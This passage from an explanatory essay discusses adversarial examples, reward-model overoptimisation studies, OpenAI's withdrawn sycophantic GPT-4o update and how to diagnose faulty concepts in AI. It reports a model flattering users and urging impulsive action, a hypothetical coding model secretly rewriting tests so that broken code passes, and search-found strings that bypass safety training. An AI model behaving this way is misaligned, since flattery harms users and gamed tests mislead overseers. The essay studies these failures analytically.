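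Soares replied that someone should ask such a system for the "faciest possible thing", which he expected to be monstrous. Another participant pointed out that the portraits come from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Lists of numbers near zero are the most probable, so he set every number to zero and got an ordinary face.

Others thought this was the wrong test, because the most probable face is different from the picture that a face classifier would score highest. A generator learns what pictures of faces are usually like, and sampling from it turns random numbers into a picture. A classifier takes a picture and returns a score for how much it looks like a face. To maximise that score, a program starts with any picture, even random noise, and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the score. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction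 that raises the score, and repeats both steps many times.

Suppose a classifier gives one point for each eye and two for a nose, and calls anything with four or more points a face. It can separate portraits from landscapes almost perfectly. But a picture of 100 eyes scores 100, while a real face scores 4. A generator trained on portraits will hardly ever produce 100 eyes, because its training data contains no pictures like that. A program that maximises the classifier's score will start adding eyes at once, because each one adds a point.

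Researchers use this kind of search, called feature visualisation, to find out what a given part of a network responds to. Without extra constraints, it tends to produce noise or repeated fragments. Google's DeepDream program made the effect famous in 2015 by filling ordinary photographs with eyes and animal faces.

A classifier can steer a generator towards pictures that the classifier scores highly. This often works well because the generator keeps the results close to ordinary pictures. One of Soares's defenders argued that this safeguard makes pictures more typical at the expense of quality, but does little harm with faces because they are common in the training pictures. He predicted that a generator trained on everything except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a face classifier steered it. A very good future might also be unlike anything in the training data, so an AI that stayed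 close to familiar plans might never reach it. His opponent replied that people plan for strange futures without much difficulty, and that a model can learn new things by training on the results of its own plans.

Grace is right that a network can learn a complicated concept from examples without omitting any essential part, and earlier writers had given little reason to expect this. But the portraits don't show that a score learned from the same pictures would be safe to maximise. An AI that imitated good plans would depend mostly on the ability the portraits demonstrate, while one that searched for the highest-scoring plan would also need a score that was accurate for plans nobody had imagined.

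### Predictive features that people don't use

A search for a classifier's mistakes can find inputs that look ordinary to people. Researchers can often take a photograph of a dog, change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and make a classifier call it a cat. They call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when a classifier makes these mistakes, it is often responding to real patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures. Many researchers had regarded the mistakes as glitches. The paper defined a feature f as any function that gives a picture x a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero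 even when an adversary makes the small change to each picture that lowers y × f(x) the most.

Suppose a faint texture gives +1 in 80% of cat pictures and 20% of dog pictures, and −1 in the rest. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so relying on it helps a classifier tell cats from dogs. But if an invisible change can reverse the texture in any picture, its worst-case usefulness is −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

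To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They gave each training picture a randomly chosen target category, then altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that category. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

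In a stricter version, every picture in a category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats. The network trained on these labels still classified 43.7% of normal pictures correctly, so it must have learned a lot from patterns that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon, because ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer ears to an equally predictive texture. They also suggested that an example made to fool one network often fools others because the networks have learned the same invisible features. This complicates the hopeful reading of natural abstractions. Different networks may converge on a feature because it is in the data, even if people don't use it.

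Later researchers disputed parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the invisible patterns are as useful as natural ones, on the grounds that a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguished examples that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. The distinction matters when one network is used to check another, because the second might catch a bug in the first but would probably rely on the same predictive patterns.

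The problem also occurs with text. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), researchers showed in 2023 that strings of text found by a search could reliably bypass language models' safety training, and that the same strings worked on other models.

One partial remedy is to include adversarial changes in training, so that a network can't rely on features that a small change would reverse. Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained this way to make a new set of pictures that kept mainly the features it used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier that resisted adversarial changes fairly well. But the designers have to decide which changes count as small, and this builds in a human idea of similarity that the original pictures didn't supply.

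The partial-comprehension claim predicts mistakes in unfamiliar cases, but an adversarial photograph of a dog looks familiar to people. It is unusual only in features that the network uses and people don't. People therefore can't always tell by looking whether a case is far from a network's training examples.

### How a reward model learns to score answers

Developers of language models optimise against a learned concept whenever they use a reward model, which is typically a language model altered to score an answer instead of predicting the next word. They train it on pairs of answers, with a record of which one people preferred. If the model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

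1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as well as possible. The comparisons cover only the kinds of answers that people have seen, but a language model trained to get high scores may start to write other kinds.

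Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising answers for a learned reward model's score. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, instead of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

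One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

They measured how far the answers had moved from the language model's original behaviour by KL divergence, and used its square root, d, in their formulas for the gold score:

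Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger β makes the gold score fall sooner.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Suppose a share u of all answers score below a given one. Best-of-n sampling makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. Averaging the natural logarithm of this number over the answers picked gives

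KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9, so d is about 2.43. The table shows the gold score for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
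| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, choosing from about 148 answers works best, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues settled on their formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall if the noise is independent of the gold score and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected gold score is then the proxy's score multiplied by

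Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Noise with heavier tails, as in the discussion of edge instantiation, could cancel the gain.

Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mostly from answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For instance, if the longer answer was always better in those comparisons, the proxy might learn to score longer answers higher without limit. A language model that maximised that score would then write extremely long answers. They had seen overlong answers in other experiments. Their explanation is close to what the partial-comprehension claim predicts.

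The failure also occurred without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. In that study, smaller models also tended to extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues found that proxies held up better when they were larger or trained on more data. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning, the usual safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping earlier. Collecting new comparisons as the answers change should help more. If their formula for reinforcement learning holds in each round, dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. They expected the formula to break down if the rounds became very short.

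The main weakness of the experiment is that it used another network as its standard of truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that human labels can also differ from what people want, and that their experiment left this out. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted those human judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

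### More data, larger judges and judges that reason

Grace had expected more data to bring an AI's values closer to ours. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much optimisation the extra data can support. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a proxy chose from up to 8,192 answers.

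The best achievable gold score rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a score that rises in proportion to M. But log M without the square root explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

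Aouad and colleagues derived their formula from a theory in which the qualities of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution. If σ measures how much quality varies, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence, the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so this ceiling stops rising once n is a few times the number of comparisons. A real reward model can generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the theory accounts for only through p. But if the theory is even roughly right, collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to prepare a score for a much more powerful search.

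Letting a judge reason before it answers can make it more accurate on a fixed test but worse for training other models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to say which of two stories was better, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. On a fixed set of story pairs, the judges that reasoned agreed more often with a larger gold judge at every size tested. But when the researchers used the judges to train other language models to write stories, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writers in seven of eight matched settings, according to the same gold judge.

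One reasoning judge also became less useful for training another model as it became more accurate. It agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of training and on 82.3% after 300, but training a model against the earlier version produced better writing. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will work as a training target.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was to blame, because the two kinds of judge also had different training. The gold judge also answered immediately, so its preferences may have been similar to those of the other judges that did. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories by the two kinds of writer, it preferred the story by the writer whose judge answered immediately in only 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance.

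Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer they were training. But the gold judge could rate a writer highly despite an obvious fault. In one setting with a judge that answered immediately, 94% of the stories the writer produced at its peak began with the same line. A reader of a hundred of these stories would surely notice, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalise a writer for repeating itself across many stories.

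Mathematical problems give a firmer standard than stories because they have right answers. *Reward Under Attack* studied reward models that score each step of reasoning. Language models trained on those scores earned nearly perfect ones, while the share of problems they solved correctly hardly changed. Part of the gain in scores came from changes in style. Overoptimisation therefore can't be explained here as only a disagreement between two networks.

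Together these results support a modest form of the claim about optimisation. Optimising for a learned score improves real quality for a while, and for longer when the score is better, but we can't tell from the score's accuracy on ordinary answers when the improvement will stop.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after a failure of this general kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

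OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

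The tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

If OpenAI is right, its main signal already gave flattery lower scores. That is evidence against reading this as a case of a misdrawn concept, in which OpenAI's scores counted flattery as a good answer. The company's written guidelines for its models also discouraged sycophancy, so the people in charge knew where they wanted the boundary. OpenAI didn't publish scores for individual answers, so outsiders can't check how well the main signal detected flattery.

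The raters' approval explains more, because people often press thumbs-up when an answer pleases them, and flattery is pleasing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. A signal that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still have favoured some flattery, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have corrected it. Hibbard's plan to reward machines for smiles had a similar weakness. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

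Weighting explains why the problem appeared when it did. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66. If the scores stay the same but each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI therefore most likely gave too much weight to a signal that measured approval fairly well. This is good evidence that optimising a proxy can produce behaviour developers don't want, even after favourable tests, but weak evidence that AI learns the wrong boundary for "good answer". The search also wasn't especially extreme, since the update was one of several routine changes to the model's personality.

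### Telling a faulty concept from a faulty motive

A system that can recognise what went wrong in cases like these may not have a distorted idea of what we value, although people often cite such cases as evidence that AI does.

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to make a program pass its tests, and the model secretly rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. If the model is then shown a record of this and classifies it as something the developer wouldn't have wanted, its concept of a working program is probably sound. It rewrote the tests anyway, perhaps because training had rewarded passing them. This failure is closer to the genie argument than to a misdrawn category.

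The model might answer insincerely, because the question suggests that something was wrong. It would be better to show the model other systems' programs, some honest and some with rewritten tests, and ask which ones the developers would accept. This is similar to the test suggested earlier for models trained on insecure code.

The choice of which system to question also matters. A language model may pad its answers because a reward model scores padding highly, even if the language model can correctly say that readers dislike it. The fault is in the concept of a good answer held by the reward model, which produced the training score, so questioning the language model won't reveal it.

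| Failure | How the system that judges it responds | What informed people think | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered photograph of a dog | The classifier says "cat" | It is a dog | The classifier's concept |
| A padded answer | The reward model gives it a high score | It is too long | The reward model's concept |
| A flattering answer | The signal from users gives it a high score | Many like it at first, though it may harm them | Using approval as the target, or giving it too much weight |
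| Rewritten tests | The coding model says they were unwanted | They were unwanted | What the coding model pursues |

The classifier is the simplest case because it has no goal that could lead it to label an image "cat" after internally representing it as something else. For language models, a wrong answer about an exploit is better evidence of a faulty concept than the exploit itself, if the model understood what happened and had no reason to lie.

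A right answer covers only the one exploit the model was given. A model that correctly judges rewritten tests to be wrong might still approve of some other trick that nobody has shown it. To find out, researchers would have to search for plans that the model rates highly and explain them fully to people. If people rejected those plans, the model's concept would have failed despite passing the simpler test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise recommends testing automated judges after another model has been trained to score highly with them, and it describes certifying that a judge will stay accurate as an open problem.
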